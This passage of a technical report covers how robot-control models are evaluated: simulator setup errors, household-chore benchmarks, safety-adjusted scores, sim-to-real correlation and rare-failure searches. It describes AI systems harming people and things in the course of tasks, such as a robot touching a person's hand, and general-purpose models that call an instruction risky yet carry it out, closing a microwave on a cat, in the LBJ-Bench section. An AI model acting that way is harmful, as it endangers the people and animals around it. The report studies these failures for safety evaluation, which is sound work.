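Other mismatches were just as hard to spot. A policy's seven output numbers may stand for a target position or for a change from the current one, and the numbers alone are not enough to tell which. Confusing the two reduced success to zero. Using a different convention for rotations cut OpenVLA-OFT's score on long tasks from 95% to 56%. In another simulator, Nvidia's GR00T N1.6 never succeeded until the team supplied a sensor reading that the public version lacked. It then reached 59.7%, eight points below the published figure.

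Mistakes like these usually lower a score, so a developer who sets up a rival's policy carelessly will make their own look better, even unintentionally. Results on other benchmarks could expose the error, but 81% of the more than 500 models on Choi and colleagues' leaderboard had results on only one benchmark.

### Fifty household chores

BEHAVIOR-1K is a simulated benchmark of 1,000 household activities, and its 2025 challenge used 50 of them, such as boxing up books, cooking bacon and putting shoes on a rack. The winning team, Robot Learning Collective, built on π0.5 and achieved a Q-score of 26%. The BEHAVIOR Challenge's *Challenge Leaderboard* defines the Q-score as the fraction of a task's sub-goals that the policy completes. If a task has several acceptable end states, the score uses the one the robot came closest to.

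Rasouli, Wu and colleagues (2026) examined the two best policies in *How VLAs (Really) Work In Open-World Environments*. They divided 500 recordings of the winning policy, ten for each task, among eight robotics experts, who noted the cause of each sub-goal failure. The researchers then sorted the failures into ten types.

Failed grasps affected more tasks than any other type of failure. The robot often misjudged how far away an object was, or tried to lift a book that it should first have slid to the edge of the table. Collisions were also common, usually with furniture or objects the robot was not handling, although the rooms were fairly uncluttered.

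Other failures came from confusion about the task. The robot would pick up an object in each hand before opening the cabinet they belonged in. It also put a chicken on the shoe rack and a shoe in the fridge. The remaining types of failure were stopping abruptly, mistaking one object for another, navigating badly, handling objects poorly, failing at a skill such as opening or flipping, and putting things in the wrong place.

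The policy's scores were also hard to reproduce. Rasouli and colleagues reran the policy with the published network and random seeds, and the results differed from the posted scores on most tasks. The gap exceeded 27% for storing food, assembling gift baskets and sorting household items. The researchers suspect that the lighting, shadows or appearance of objects in the simulator varies slightly from run to run.

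On about half the tasks, the posted results leaned towards complete success or complete failure. With ten trials per task, a task's score changes by 30 percentage points if three runs switch from success to failure, or from failure to success.

### The dropped mixer

The Q-score depends only on where things end up. If a task has $N$ sub-goals and $g_i$ is 1 when the robot achieves sub-goal $i$ and 0 otherwise, then

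$$Q = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} g_i$$

Rasouli and colleagues propose a safety-adjusted version:

$$sQ = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} g_i\,p_i\,h_i$$

Here $p_i$ is 0 if an object that should stand upright, such as a kettle, ends up tilted by more than 30 degrees, and 1 otherwise. The factor $h_i$ is 0 if the robot drops or mishandles a critical object, and 1 otherwise. Critical objects include electrical devices, fragile things, full containers and cooked food.

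Suppose the robot has to put three kitchen appliances in a cabinet and close the door. It gets all three inside but leaves the door open, so it completes three of four sub-goals and its Q-score is 0.75. But it dropped the mixer on the way, so the mixer no longer counts and the safety-adjusted score is 2/4, or 0.50.

Rasouli and colleagues reran both policies on 20 moderately difficult tasks that involve some contact with other objects, such as a table or a chopping board.

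| Average over 20 tasks | Winner | Runner-up |
|---|---|---|
| Q-score | 0.256 | 0.192 |
| Safety-adjusted score | 0.239 | 0.173 |
| Violations involving the task's target objects, per task | 0.53 | 0.59 |
| Violations involving other objects, per task | 0.35 | 0.31 |

The adjustment lowers the averages by only about 0.02, but a violation can reduce the score only if the robot goes on to achieve the sub-goal, so the small drop doesn't mean the robots were mostly harmless. When cooking bacon, the runner-up averaged 4.8 violations involving target objects, yet its score was 0.057 both before and after the adjustment, because it had earned almost no credit for the penalty to reduce. A policy that can't grasp objects also has no opportunity to commit some violations, such as dropping a plate from a height.

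A further score, intended to account for other objects, has a similar problem. It adds a point for each supporting object, such as a chopping board, that the robot leaves undamaged and within 10 centimetres of its original position. On the cabbage-cooking task, the winner scored 0.389 without achieving any sub-goals, while a robot that never moved would have scored 0.556.

A more capable policy will handle more objects, so its total violations could rise even as each movement becomes safer. Dividing violations by the work done gives a fairer comparison. The winner committed about 3.4 violations for each full task's worth of completed sub-goals, and the runner-up about 4.7. The two policies had almost the same number of violations per task, but the runner-up completed fewer sub-goals.

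Even these counts cover only objects in the task description, so they miss collisions with anything else in the room. *RoboLab* logs some events of this kind, including dropped objects, wrong grasps and gripper collisions. In one *RoboLab* rollout that counts as a success, the robot missed the bin with a milk jug and mistakenly put an orange in the bin.

For 2026, the organisers enlarged the BEHAVIOR Challenge to 100 tasks in seven scenes, four of them new, and scheduled the winners' announcement for 4 November. The ranking still uses success with partial credit. Because the tasks and scenes have changed, comparing the winning score with the 26% of 2025 would not by itself measure progress. That would require running both years' winners on the same tasks.

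### Agreement with physical trials

Researchers usually check a simulator by running the same policies in it and on a physical robot. The Pearson correlation, $r$, measures how closely the two sets of scores follow a straight line, and 1 is a perfect fit. The mean maximum rank violation (MMRV) measures how badly the simulator misorders the policies:

$$\text{MMRV} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\max_{j}\;|R_i - R_j|\cdot \mathbf{1}\bigl[(S_i < S_j) \neq (R_i < R_j)\bigr]$$

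$R_i$ is the real score of policy $i$, $S_i$ is its simulated score, and the last factor is 1 when the simulator puts policies $i$ and $j$ in the wrong order and 0 otherwise. For each policy, the formula finds the largest difference in real score between it and any policy that the simulator ranks in the wrong order relative to it, then averages these differences over all policies.

Suppose three policies succeed 80%, 60% and 50% of the time in reality and 40%, 20% and 30% in simulation. The simulator ranks the last two in the wrong order, and their real success rates differ by 0.10. The mean maximum rank violation (MMRV) is $(0 + 0.10 + 0.10)/3$, or about 0.07, and the Pearson correlation between real and simulated success rates is about 0.65.

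Neither the correlation nor the MMRV shows whether the simulated success rates are accurate. If three policies had real success rates of 90%, 80% and 70% and the simulator gave 45%, 40% and 35%, the correlation would be a perfect 1 and the MMRV a perfect 0. Like RoboArena's ranking, such a simulator could help a developer choose a policy but would not show how often the robot will fail.

In *PolaRiS*, Jain, Zhang and colleagues (2025) built simulated copies of real scenes from short videos, with less than 20 minutes of human work per scene. They compared four VLAs in six scenes, running each policy 20 times on a physical robot and 50 times in simulation per scene. The correlation between simulated and real performance averaged 0.9, and the lowest for any scene was 0.81. On LIBERO, nearly all the policies scored between 90% and 95%, although their real performance ranged from poor to good.

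Jain and colleagues obtained the strong correlation only after briefly fine-tuning every policy on about 350 simulated demonstrations from other scenes. Without this fine-tuning, the correlation was too low to rank the policies accurately, but too much fine-tuning also weakened the correlation. The policy tested in the simulator is therefore a slightly altered copy of the one that would control the real robot.

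Four policies are also too few to estimate a correlation precisely. A correlation of 0.9 computed from four points has an approximate 95% confidence interval from −0.45 to nearly 1. Similar results across six scenes make pure luck unlikely, but all six scenes involve the same four policies. *RoboLab* likewise ranked four policies in the same order as RoboArena's physical trials, which would happen by chance about once in 24 times.

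*REALM* makes a broader comparison, using nearly 800 pairs of real and simulated rollouts across three VLAs, seven tasks and five kinds of change. Sedlacek and colleagues adjusted the simulated arm until it followed recorded movements much as the real one did, and needed no simulated training data. Real and simulated results correlated strongly, with a low MMRV, both overall and for each kind of change. This is good evidence that the simulator can show which changes hurt performance, at least for this robot and these rigid objects.

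X Square Robot reports that simulated and real-world results on X2Real have a correlation of 0.84 for task progress and 0.74 for success rate. Both figures come from one policy on eight tasks, so they show whether the simulator identifies the hard tasks, but not whether it can rank policies. On the five easier tasks alone, the correlations were 0.99 for progress and 0.96 for success.

The three precision tasks account for the difference. The policy put a pair of glasses on a shelf in 70% of real attempts but never in simulation. The legs of the simulated glasses often folded after a failed first try, leaving the policy in a situation that its training had not covered. Behaviour can differ even when success rates are similar. The policy put a spoon in a bowl in 100% of real attempts and 80% of simulated ones. It picked up the real spoon on the first try, but needed about ten tries in one simulated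 run.

A simulator can also pause while a policy decides what to do, so a success score can leave out how slow the decisions are. X Square Robot tested OpenAI's general-purpose model GPT-6 Astra as a robot policy, and it succeeded in 36.2% of attempts in unfamiliar settings, slightly more than the company's own policy. But the model took more than 30 seconds to make each decision, and the simulation paused each time. In a real kitchen, a glass rolling towards the edge of the counter would fall before the model could respond.

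### Correcting a simulator with a few physical trials

If a simulator is wrong by a consistent amount, a small number of physical trials can reveal the error. Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, use a statistical method called prediction-powered inference. They run $n$ trials both on the robot and in simulation, with the same object in the same position, and $N$ further trials in simulation only. In its simplest form, the estimate of real performance is

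$$\hat{\mu} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{\text{extra}} S_i \;+\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{\text{paired}} (R_i - S_i)$$

The corrected estimate of a policy's real-world score is its average simulated score minus the simulator's average error. If the policy averages 70% in 2,000 simulated trials, but in 60 paired trials it averages 62% in simulation and 50% in reality, the simulator overestimates the score by 12 points and the corrected estimate is 58%.

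The method also gives a confidence interval that is valid even with few trials and a poor simulator, as long as the paired trials are a random sample of the conditions of interest. The interval is narrower than one from physical trials alone only if the simulator's errors vary less from trial to trial than the real scores do.

Badithela and colleagues tested two policies on about 120 objects, mostly toy kitchen items. For a policy trained on a single task, simulated and real scores correlated at 0.72, and the method reduced the number of physical trials needed by over 25%. For a fine-tuned π0, the correlation was 0.59 and the reduction was over 20%.

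When the researchers left out the one starting position, of four, where π0 did worst, the correlation fell to about −0.05 and the simulations no longer saved anything. The simulator could predict that π0 would struggle from that position, but not which attempts would fail from the others. More computing power could help only up to a point, because the small number of paired trials limits how precisely anyone can measure the simulator's error.

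This limit matters most for serious failures. If none occurs in the 60 physical trials, those trials can't show how often the simulator misses such failures. Alone, they can only put the rate of serious failures below about 5%, however many simulated trials a developer adds.

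## Searching for rare failures with learned simulators and hazard tests

Ordinary trials will probably miss an event that happens at one dinner in 10,000, such as a child's hand coming near the closing gripper. Failures also become harder to find as a policy improves, because a fixed number of randomly chosen tests will contain fewer of them. *Policy-Level Recursive Self-Improvement for Embodied AI with a Criticality World Model* (He, Tian and colleagues, 2026) calls this the "curse of rarity".

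So a developer has to create the rare event. One way is to construct the situation, for example by placing a dummy hand beside the gripper in every trial. Another is to have software search many test conditions for ones in which the policy fails. A few hundred trials of either kind may show that a failure is possible, but they do not show how common it would be in a home. In *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026) argue that the safe deployment of AI agents in general depends on how often catastrophic events might occur, not on whether they can.

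### Google DeepMind's Veo study

A learned simulator makes it cheap to construct dangerous scenes, because nobody has to build them or stand in them. Choromanski, Devin and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator*, tested this idea at Google DeepMind with a two-armed tabletop robot and Veo 2, a model that generates video. A test of an unfamiliar scene goes as follows:

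1. A researcher takes an image from the robot's overhead camera and describes a change in words, such as adding a pink brush to a scene with a banana. An image editor makes the change, and the researcher adjusts the robot's instruction to match, so that it names the brush instead of the banana.
2. One version of Veo generates matching views for the other three cameras, one at the side and one on each wrist.
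3. The policy receives the images and the instruction and outputs a second of movements.
4. Another version of Veo, fine-tuned on robot recordings, generates the video those movements would produce. The policy responds to the new images, and the loop continues for eight seconds.
5. People watch the video and mark it as a success or a failure.
6. To check the prediction, the researchers recreate the scene as closely as they can on a physical robot and run the same policy.

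The study includes more than 1,600 physical trials. In ordinary scenes, the researchers compared eight versions of a Gemini Robotics policy on five tasks, using 80 combinations of scene and instruction. Some instructions had typos or were in another language. The simulator ranked the eight versions accurately but predicted lower success rates than the robots achieved.

The researchers then tested four changes: a coloured cloth in the background, a small soft toy on the table, a large soft toy, and an unfamiliar object for the robot to handle. For the policy that had done best in ordinary scenes, the simulator predicted that the toys would affect performance least, the background more and the new object most. Physical trials produced almost exactly the same order, with an MMRV of 0.06. Predicted and real success rates had a correlation of 0.86, but this figure is imprecise because it is based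 on only a handful of conditions.

The simulator also compared five versions of the policy well when the background changed or toys appeared. It was weakest with new objects, partly because all the versions did badly and there was little difference to detect. The videos still showed that in many of the best policy's failures, the robot went for a familiar object instead of the one in the instruction, such as the banana when told to move the brush.

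The simulator has more trouble with contact, especially when objects are small. In one video, a new object appears while the gripper is handling something else. Predicting too little success can also hide hazards. If the simulated robot fails to pick up a knife that the real robot would have picked up, the video can't show what happens next. Eight-second videos are also too short to cover most household jobs.

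### Unsafe behaviour reproduced on a real robot

Choromanski and colleagues also used the simulator to look for unsafe behaviour. They generated pairs of scenes and requests, then used a Gemini model to keep only those that met three conditions. The scene had to contain a hazard, recognising the danger had to require both the request and the image, and something had to be ambiguous, such as which bottle to pick up or where to put it. They left out plainly dangerous requests, such as pouring bleach on an electronic device, because software can reject those before the robot moves.

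They describe two unsafe behaviours that they found in the videos and then reproduced physically with props. When told "Quick, grab the red block!", the robot moved towards the block and touched a person's hand. When told to close a laptop, it did so without first removing a pair of scissors, which could have broken the screen.

This is good evidence that a learned simulator can find real dangers. However, the researchers give only examples and do not report how many scenes they tried, how many predicted dangers failed to appear on the physical robot, or how many real dangers the videos missed.

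### HF-WM and its correlation of 0.983

A newer simulator, HF-WM, has come closer to physical results. *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* (Tu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 540 rollouts, from six RoboArena leaderboard policies that had all completed the same 90 test sessions. For each rollout, HF-WM received the first camera image and the robot's recorded movements and generated the rest of the video. GPT-5 then judged whether the robot had succeeded. The predicted and real success rates of the six policies had a correlation of 0.983 and an MMRV of 0.002. With six policies, an approximate 95% confidence interval for the correlation runs from 0.85 to nearly 1, so the agreement is strong even at the lower end.

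The test is easier than Google DeepMind's in one respect. HF-WM replayed movements that the policy had already made on a real robot in response to what happened there. If the robot missed a cup and reached for it again, the second reach is in the recording. The result therefore does not show how well HF-WM would work in a search for new failures, where the policy would have to respond to generated images of a scene that no robot had yet visited.

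Accurate predictions of average success are also very weak evidence that a simulator captures rare events. Suppose one rollout in 1,000 ends with a broken glass. In 540 rollouts, we would expect about half a broken glass on average. A simulator in which glass never broke would overestimate the success rate by 0.1 percentage points, and its correlation with real results would hardly change. The same applies to other rare events, such as a hand getting caught in a drawer or a cat jumping onto the counter.

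Learned simulators also struggle with more common failures. Tu and colleagues tested several simulators on 100 recordings from the DROID dataset and 100 of failed attempts. They used a second network to estimate the robot's movements from each generated video, then measured how far these differed from the movements given to the simulator. For OSCAR, one of the simulators, this error rose from 0.445 on the DROID recordings to 0.712 on the failed attempts. The researchers suspect that simulators trained mostly on successful demonstrations tend to generate successful-looking futures. That bias would cause a search for failures to miss some of them.

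HF-WM's error barely rose, from 0.328 to 0.336. During training, the researchers altered the movements in successful recordings, for instance by opening the gripper too early or shifting the arm. No real footage of these altered attempts existed. The simulator generated four videos of each, and the training rewarded those that followed the new movements and passed a physics checklist scored by a vision-language model. This training probably helps the simulator depict slips, drops and missed grasps. It is less likely to help with breaking glass, and it doesn't help the simulator predict people's behaviour, which doesn't follow from the robot's movements.

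### When tester and policy have the same gaps

RoboArena's policies were trained on DROID, which is also part of the training data for OSCAR and HF-WM, the simulators used to test them. In *OSCAR*, Wu and Gao (2026) report that their simulator's training data include 21,904 DROID recordings, and that its results had a correlation of 0.852 with real success rates across seven policies and 65 sessions.

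This overlap makes the agreement harder to interpret. The simulator may be accurate because the tests resemble its training data. It may be less accurate in a kitchen unlike any in that data, where the policy is also most likely to fail.

A gap in training data is worse when the policy and the simulator share it. If neither has learned from recordings of thin glass cracking, the policy may squeeze a wine glass too hard and the simulator may show the glass intact. The robot would then pass the test because both models made the same mistake, and more simulated trials would repeat it.

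Veo is less exposed to this problem because it was first trained on a large collection of general video, which probably shows many more hands, scissors and laptops than robot recordings do. But the Google DeepMind study has a different kind of overlap, because it used Gemini models to edit the scenes and classify which ones contained a hazard, and the policies under test belong to the Gemini Robotics family. The test may therefore omit hazards that Gemini models fail to detect.

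Physical trials avoid the circularity for any failure that the simulator finds. If the real robot also closes the laptop on the scissors, the failure is confirmed regardless of how the researchers found the scene. To check for failures that the simulator misses, the developer can randomly select scenes that passed in simulation and try them on a real robot. If 100 such trials were all safe, the rule of three would put the share of unsafe scenes among those that passed below about 3%. This check is useful for finding a bad simulator, but the bound is far too loose to certify a rare-event rate.

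### Searching near the boundary

People can construct only the dangerous scenes they have thought of. An adaptive search instead uses the results of earlier trials to choose later ones. Many searches concentrate on conditions in which the robot sometimes succeeds and sometimes fails, because testers learn little from conditions in which the outcome is almost always the same.

*ROBOGATE* (Kim, 2026) describes a two-stage search for failures in a physics simulator. A robot arm had to pick up an object and put it down while eight conditions varied, including the object's weight, friction, size and shape and the number of obstacles. The first 10,000 trials covered the full range of conditions evenly. Software then divided the range of each continuous condition into ten bins and marked those in which the arm succeeded 30% to 70% of the time. It ran another 10,000 trials in which every continuous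 condition fell in a marked bin.

The search produced a map of where the arm starts to fail. With the object's mass $m$ in kilograms, the arm has an even chance of success when the friction coefficient is

$$\mu^*(m) = \frac{1.469 + 0.419m}{3.691 - 1.400m}$$

A 0.1 kg object needs a coefficient of about 0.43, and a 1 kg object needs about 0.82. (Kim's text gives 0.62 for the heavier object, which doesn't match the formula.) A factory could use such a map to decide which parts the robot should not handle.

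The second stage was only moderately successful. About 31% of its trials fell in the zone where success and failure are both common, and they slightly improved a statistical model's ability to predict which trials would fail. The controller was also a fixed program rather than a VLA. Kim ran seven VLAs on a separate set of 68 industrial scenes, but none ever succeeded, and a boundary search needs a policy that sometimes succeeds. One of the seven was a version of GR00T N1.6 that had scored 97.65% on part of LIBERO. Kim blames differences between the two simulators, but a setup error is also possible, since Choi and colleagues saw another GR00T N1.6 fail every time until they supplied a missing sensor reading.

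He and colleagues guide the search with a small network instead of bins. The network, trained on the outcomes of earlier rollouts, scores how risky each possible scene is, and the search picks risky scenes more often. They then use those scenes to train a specialist policy, which takes over when the risk looks high. Failure rates fell by 8% to 25% on VLA benchmarks. The network's scores rank scenes by risk and are not probabilities, but repairing failures this way does not require knowing how common they are.

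### From found failures to a failure rate

The same arm in Kim's study succeeded in 33.3% of the evenly spread trials, 63.9% of the trials near the boundary and 48.6% of the two sets together. Only the choice of test conditions differed. None of these figures is the success rate to expect in a factory, because even the evenly spread trials treat unusual objects as if they were as common as ordinary ones. The number of failures a search finds depends on how it chooses test conditions as well as on the robot.

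Importance sampling can correct for this. Let $p(s)$ be the probability of a scene $s$ in real use and $q(s)$ its probability in the test. With $y_i = 1$ for a failure and 0 otherwise, the estimated failure rate over $n$ trials is

$$\hat{f} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i\,y_i, \qquad w_i = \frac{p(s_i)}{q(s_i)}$$

Each failure counts for less if its scene is more common in the test than in the real world, and for more if its scene is rarer in the test.

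Suppose a hand is near the gripper in one real task out of 1,000, and a developer puts a dummy hand there in half of 1,000 trials. The robot touches the hand in 20 of those 500 trials and does nothing dangerous in the other 500. The raw failure rate is 2%. But each failure has a weight of 0.001/0.5, or 0.002, so the estimate is

$$\hat{f} = \frac{20 \times 0.002}{1{,}000} = 0.00004$$

or one dangerous contact in 25,000 tasks. A developer who tested ordinary tasks would need about 500,000 of them to see 20 such contacts.

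However, the estimate is fragile because each ordinary task has a weight of 0.999/0.5, or about 2. If one of the 500 trials without a hand had gone dangerously wrong, the estimate would have jumped from one in 25,000 to about one in 490. By the rule of three, 500 clean trials only put the failure rate in ordinary tasks below 0.6%. The focused trials are very informative about hands near the gripper, but they don't tighten that limit.

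The correction also needs $q$ to be above zero for every scene that can occur. Kim's second stage always included at least one obstacle, so reweighting those trials cannot show how the arm performs on a clear table. *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (2026) uses a common safeguard, a "defensive mixture" that always draws some trials from ordinary use. If a tenth of the trials are drawn from ordinary use, no weight can exceed ten.

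Even with that safeguard, a search can miss a whole type of failure. *Safe cross-entropy-based importance sampling for rare event simulations* (2025) gives a mathematical example with three separate failure regions, in which one adaptive method missed the third and produced a biased estimate. A search that learns to concentrate on knives may likewise never test the robot with a bottle of drain cleaner.

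Some rare failures come from the policy's own randomness rather than from an unusual scene. Yang and colleagues estimate how often these failures occur by altering a model's weights until the rare output becomes common, then correcting for the change. They studied events as rare as one in a billion in models with up to about 2.6 billion parameters. The correction requires the probability of each output, which is hard to obtain from many robot policies, including those that use flow matching. Reweighting scenes avoids this difficulty but still requires $p$, the frequency of each scene in real homes, which no simulator can supply.

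### Whether robots react to danger they can see

The searches above look for scenes in which a policy does harm. Other tests present the policy with an obvious danger and measure its response.

In *Beyond Behaviour*, Vo and Phung (October 2026) did this with three VLAs: GR00T N1.7, VLA-JEPA and X-VLA. They used 1,506 generated videos in which a robot causes harm, for example by dropping a mug, starting a fire or stabbing a person. Of these, 306 came from *HomeSafe-Bench* (2026), which tests whether vision-language models notice unsafe actions, and the rest came from the RoboShackles dataset. Each VLA received one frame at a time with the instruction "complete the household task".

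The researchers first measured how sharply each network's internal signals changed from one frame to the next, compared with changes in calm parts of the videos. The signals in the vision and language parts became more unusual as the harm approached and were most unusual when it became visible. The part that generates movements responded less.

They then took the first movement that each policy produced and placed the gripper and the danger in a simple simulated scene. If the gripper starts at distance $d_0$ from the danger, ends at $d_1$ and moves a distance $m$ in between, the score is

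$$R = \frac{d_0 - d_1}{m}$$

A gripper that moves 4 centimetres and ends 3 centimetres closer to the danger scores 0.75. Vo and Phung count scores above 0.5 as heading straight for the danger and scores below −0.5 as moving away. On RoboShackles, all three policies mostly moved towards the danger. On the other videos, GR00T N1.7 and VLA-JEPA also mostly moved towards it, while X-VLA moved towards, away and sideways about equally often.

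The internal signals changed near visible harm, and the robot usually moved towards it anyway. This is worrying, but the evidence is weaker than it sounds. Harmful events also involve a lot of movement on screen. When the researchers compared frames with similar amounts of visual change, the difference in the vision and language signals shrank to about a third of its original size, so the signals may reflect sudden change more than danger. The researchers also did not measure how the policies moved in calm frames. A robot often works in the same place where it causes harm, so a policy might move there whether or not harm is visible. The movement test also left out most frames from the RoboShackles category showing danger to a person, because the scenes were too hard to reconstruct.

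### Knowing the risk and doing it anyway

*Look Before You Jump In* (Chang, Yang and colleagues, November 2026) measures consequences more directly. Its benchmark, LBJ-Bench, has 91 simulated household scenes in which carrying out the instruction causes harm. In one, the robot is told to close a microwave while a cat is in the door's path. The only safe response is to refuse or stay still. In another 12 scenes, the robot is told to do similar things with nothing at risk.

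The researchers tested eight VLAs, along with 12 general-purpose models that controlled the arm through commands such as "pick" and "place". They also asked the general-purpose models whether each instruction was risky, without giving them control of the arm.

| Model | Called the instruction risky when asked | Refused or stayed still | Caused harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 87.9% | 72.2% | 23.8% |
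| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 72.2% | 26.0% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 89.0% | 56.8% | 39.2% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 90.5% | 8.4% | 69.6% |
| π0.5, as released | not tested | 0% | 19.0% |
| π0.5, after extra training on harmless tasks | not tested | 0% | 34.6% |
| π0.5, with safety training | not tested | 0% | 20.9% |

The general-purpose models usually recognised the danger when asked about it, but often went ahead with the dangerous action when they controlled the robot. In about half of the harmful episodes, their notes never mentioned the victim or the hazard. Reminding the models that the people and animals in the images were living beings reduced the rate of harm from 37.4% to 30.4% across the 12 models. Much of the problem thus seems to be that the models don't take the danger into account when they act.

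The VLAs almost never refrained from dangerous tasks. Their lower harm rates mostly reflect a lack of skill, since π0.5 failed to complete 81% of these tasks. Extra demonstrations of harmless tasks made it more capable and nearly doubled the harm. Improving a VLA's success rate may therefore make it more dangerous unless it also learns when not to act.

### Hazards with and without published tests

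LBJ-Bench has the widest coverage among these tests. It draws on 57 household hazards from safety standards and insurance surveys, and includes the 17 that a tabletop arm could cause and the simulator could show.

| Hazard | What the tests include | What they leave out |
|---|---|---|
| Children | A baby lying still near hot pans, knives, doors and medicines | A child who crawls, reaches or grabs |
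| Pets | A still kitten and puppy in similar scenes | An animal that moves |
| Fire | Objects near a lit burner or candle; generated videos of fires | Real heat, spreading flames and burning clothes |
| Liquids | Hot water near a victim; water on electrical devices | Spills that make someone slip |
| Falls | Bottles and vases left on a cabinet edge above a victim | People tripping, and a robot falling on someone |

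LBJ-Bench also covers poisoning and electric shock. The general-purpose models had their highest harm rate in the poisoning scenes, at 61.1%, and their lowest in the electric shock scenes, at 8.6%. The poisoning rate was probably high because putting medicine beside a baby looks harmless.

These results show whether the robot created a dangerous arrangement, but not whether anyone would have been hurt. The simulator does not model heat or breakage, so a pan counts as burning a hand whenever the two touch. Physical tests are much scarcer. Besides the Google DeepMind trials with the hand and the laptop, Chang and colleagues mention RoboHarm, which has five hand-picked tasks, some on a real robot, and does not test VLAs.

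LBJ-Bench also doesn't test whether a robot will stop a task it has already begun when a new hazard appears, such as a child walking into the kitchen. Every hazard in its 91 scenes is visible from the start, and 88% of the general-purpose models' safe refusals came before the arm had moved.

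## Demonstration videos and figures reported by developers

Developers publish many more robot videos than controlled trials, and some of the best-known success rates in robotics appear only in company announcements. A genuine video of a robot folding a shirt shows that the robot can do it, but whether it shows anything more depends on how the developer made the video and what they disclosed about it.

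The main problem with demonstration videos is that developers can choose which attempts to show. If a policy succeeds in only 10% of attempts, a developer who films 22 attempts has about a 90% chance of recording at least one success. If it succeeds half the time, five attempts give a 97% chance. The published clip will look the same as one from a policy that rarely fails.

### A checklist for demonstrations

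A video is much stronger evidence if the developer answers these questions:

1. Is the recording uncut? A cut can hide a failed grasp, or a person putting a dropped object back.
2. Does it play at normal speed? At ten times normal speed, a long hesitation looks like a short pause.
3. Who controls the robot: a policy, a remote operator, or each for part of the time?
4. Are the place and the objects new to the policy, and how much training data did the developer collect for this task?
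5. How many attempts did the developer make, and did anyone fix that number beforehand?
6. How often did a person step in, and does an attempt with help count as a failure?
7. What counts as success?
8. What happened in the failures, and did the robot damage anything or hurt anyone?

An uncut video of a robot working autonomously in a home that is new to its policy is some evidence that the policy transfers to new homes, but calculating a success rate requires the counts in questions 5 and 6.

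### An hour of package sorting

Figure, a US company that makes humanoid robots, released an hour-long video of a robot sorting packages on a conveyor belt. The robot moves cardboard boxes quickly, spreads out plastic packages so that a scanner can read them, and turns packages so that their barcodes face the right way. In *Where Autonomy Works*, a review for the research group Epoch AI, Rivière and Denain (2026) consider the video notable because it is uncut, while most robotics demonstrations are short and heavily edited. The claimed accuracy was 95%, and the robot recovered when it got into difficulty.

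The video does well on the checklist because it shows every attempt, including the clumsy ones. It is weak evidence of performance in new places or with new objects, since Rivière and Denain found no demonstration that the skill transfers to other types or sizes of package.

Figure wrote in *Scaling Helix* that its system was approaching human-level speed, whereas one estimate is that the robot was about four times slower than an average worker. Anyone can check the speed by counting the packages in the full hour of footage, which wouldn't be possible with a montage.

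In May 2026, Figure livestreamed robots doing similar work. It had planned one eight-hour shift, but TechRepublic's *Figure Humanoid Robots Sort Packages Non-Stop in 24/7 Demo* reports that the robots were still working after nearly 40 hours and 50,000 packages, with no reported failures.

"No failures" probably means that the system never broke down, not that the robots placed every package correctly. According to The Machine Herald's *Figure AI Streams a Fleet of Humanoids Sorting Packages* (2026), Figure did not disclose the mix of packages or the rate of misplaced ones. At the livestream's pace of about 1,250 packages an hour, the 5% error rate from the earlier video would mean about 60 mistakes an hour.

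TechRadar's *Figure AI streamed humanoid robots sorting packages for 8 hours straight* reports that some people doubted whether the stream was fully real. More footage can't settle that doubt, because a remote operator would be off camera.

### DYNA's 24-hour run

A DYNA Robotics robot folded more than 850 napkins in 24 hours. Rivière and Denain report a success rate of 99.4% and no human interventions. That success rate corresponds to about five failures, and the exact 95% confidence interval for the failure rate is about 0.2% to 1.4%. Few of the physical trials described earlier estimate a failure rate nearly as precisely.

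The interval applies only to napkins folded by one policy in one continuous run, and it assumes that one failure didn't make the next more likely. The robot took about 100 seconds per napkin, which Rivière and Denain put at roughly 60% of human speed. The worst result of a mistake was a badly folded napkin.

DYNA's robot worked for 24 hours without human intervention, which is impressive because it had to deal with its own mistakes. But by the rule of three, that result is compatible with a long-run average of one intervention every eight hours. DYNA has also shown its robots folding in an office lobby, a car park and an exhibition hall. It has paying laundry customers too, and their records are a different kind of evidence from demonstrations.

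### Generalist's 99% and 59%

In April 2026, Generalist announced that its model GEN-1 succeeded 99% of the time on average across a set of tasks. On the same tasks, its previous model averaged 64% and networks without pretraining averaged 19%, according to The Robot Report's *Generalist introduces GEN-1 general-purpose model for physical AI* (2026). Each result used about an hour of robot data.

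The Robot Report doesn't give the number of attempts behind the average, but it lists some long runs. GEN-1 folded 86 T-shirts in a row, packed more than 100 phones, folded more than 200 boxes and packed more than 1,800 blocks. Without a failure, a policy with a true success rate of 99% would have about a 42% chance of folding 86 shirts, about a 13% chance of folding 200 boxes and almost no chance of packing 1,800 blocks. If GEN-1 packed the blocks without a failure, its failure rate on that task must be far below 1%.

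If Generalist decided beforehand to fold 86 shirts, the rule of three puts the failure rate below about 3.5%. That limit doesn't hold if the company instead published the longest streak from several weeks of testing.

Generalist says some tasks need more than 99% reliability. GEN-1 can assemble a box in 12.1 seconds, or about 300 an hour, so a 1% failure rate would mean about three failed boxes an hour.

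Four months later the company published much lower figures for a newer model. Generalist AI's *GEN-1.5 Embodied Foundation Models are One-Shot Learners* describes a test of how quickly a robot can learn a new task. Someone performs the task once, usually with a pair of handheld grippers, and the 3-to-12-second recording goes into the model's 30-second memory. The robot then attempts the task without further training. Across ten short tasks, such as opening a jar or taking money out of a wallet, its success rate averaged 59%. After ten training steps on five minutes of demonstrations per task, the average rose to 83%.

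GEN-1's 99% figure is for tasks it had practised, so the new success rates are not a step back. Generalist AI calls them modest and says that skills learned from one example are more brittle. In one of the announcement's videos of improvisation, a robot that had learned to sweep a block into a bowl with a brush uses a banana instead. The video is good evidence that the model can improvise, but it doesn't show how often the improvisation works.

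### The Robot Olympics

A developer that chooses its own tasks can avoid the ones its robot is bad at. Physical Intelligence instead took its tasks from a blog post in which Benjie Holson proposed a "Robot Olympics" of everyday challenges. Holson set a bronze, a silver and a gold task in each of five categories. The gold tasks included going through a self-closing door, using a key and washing a greasy pan.

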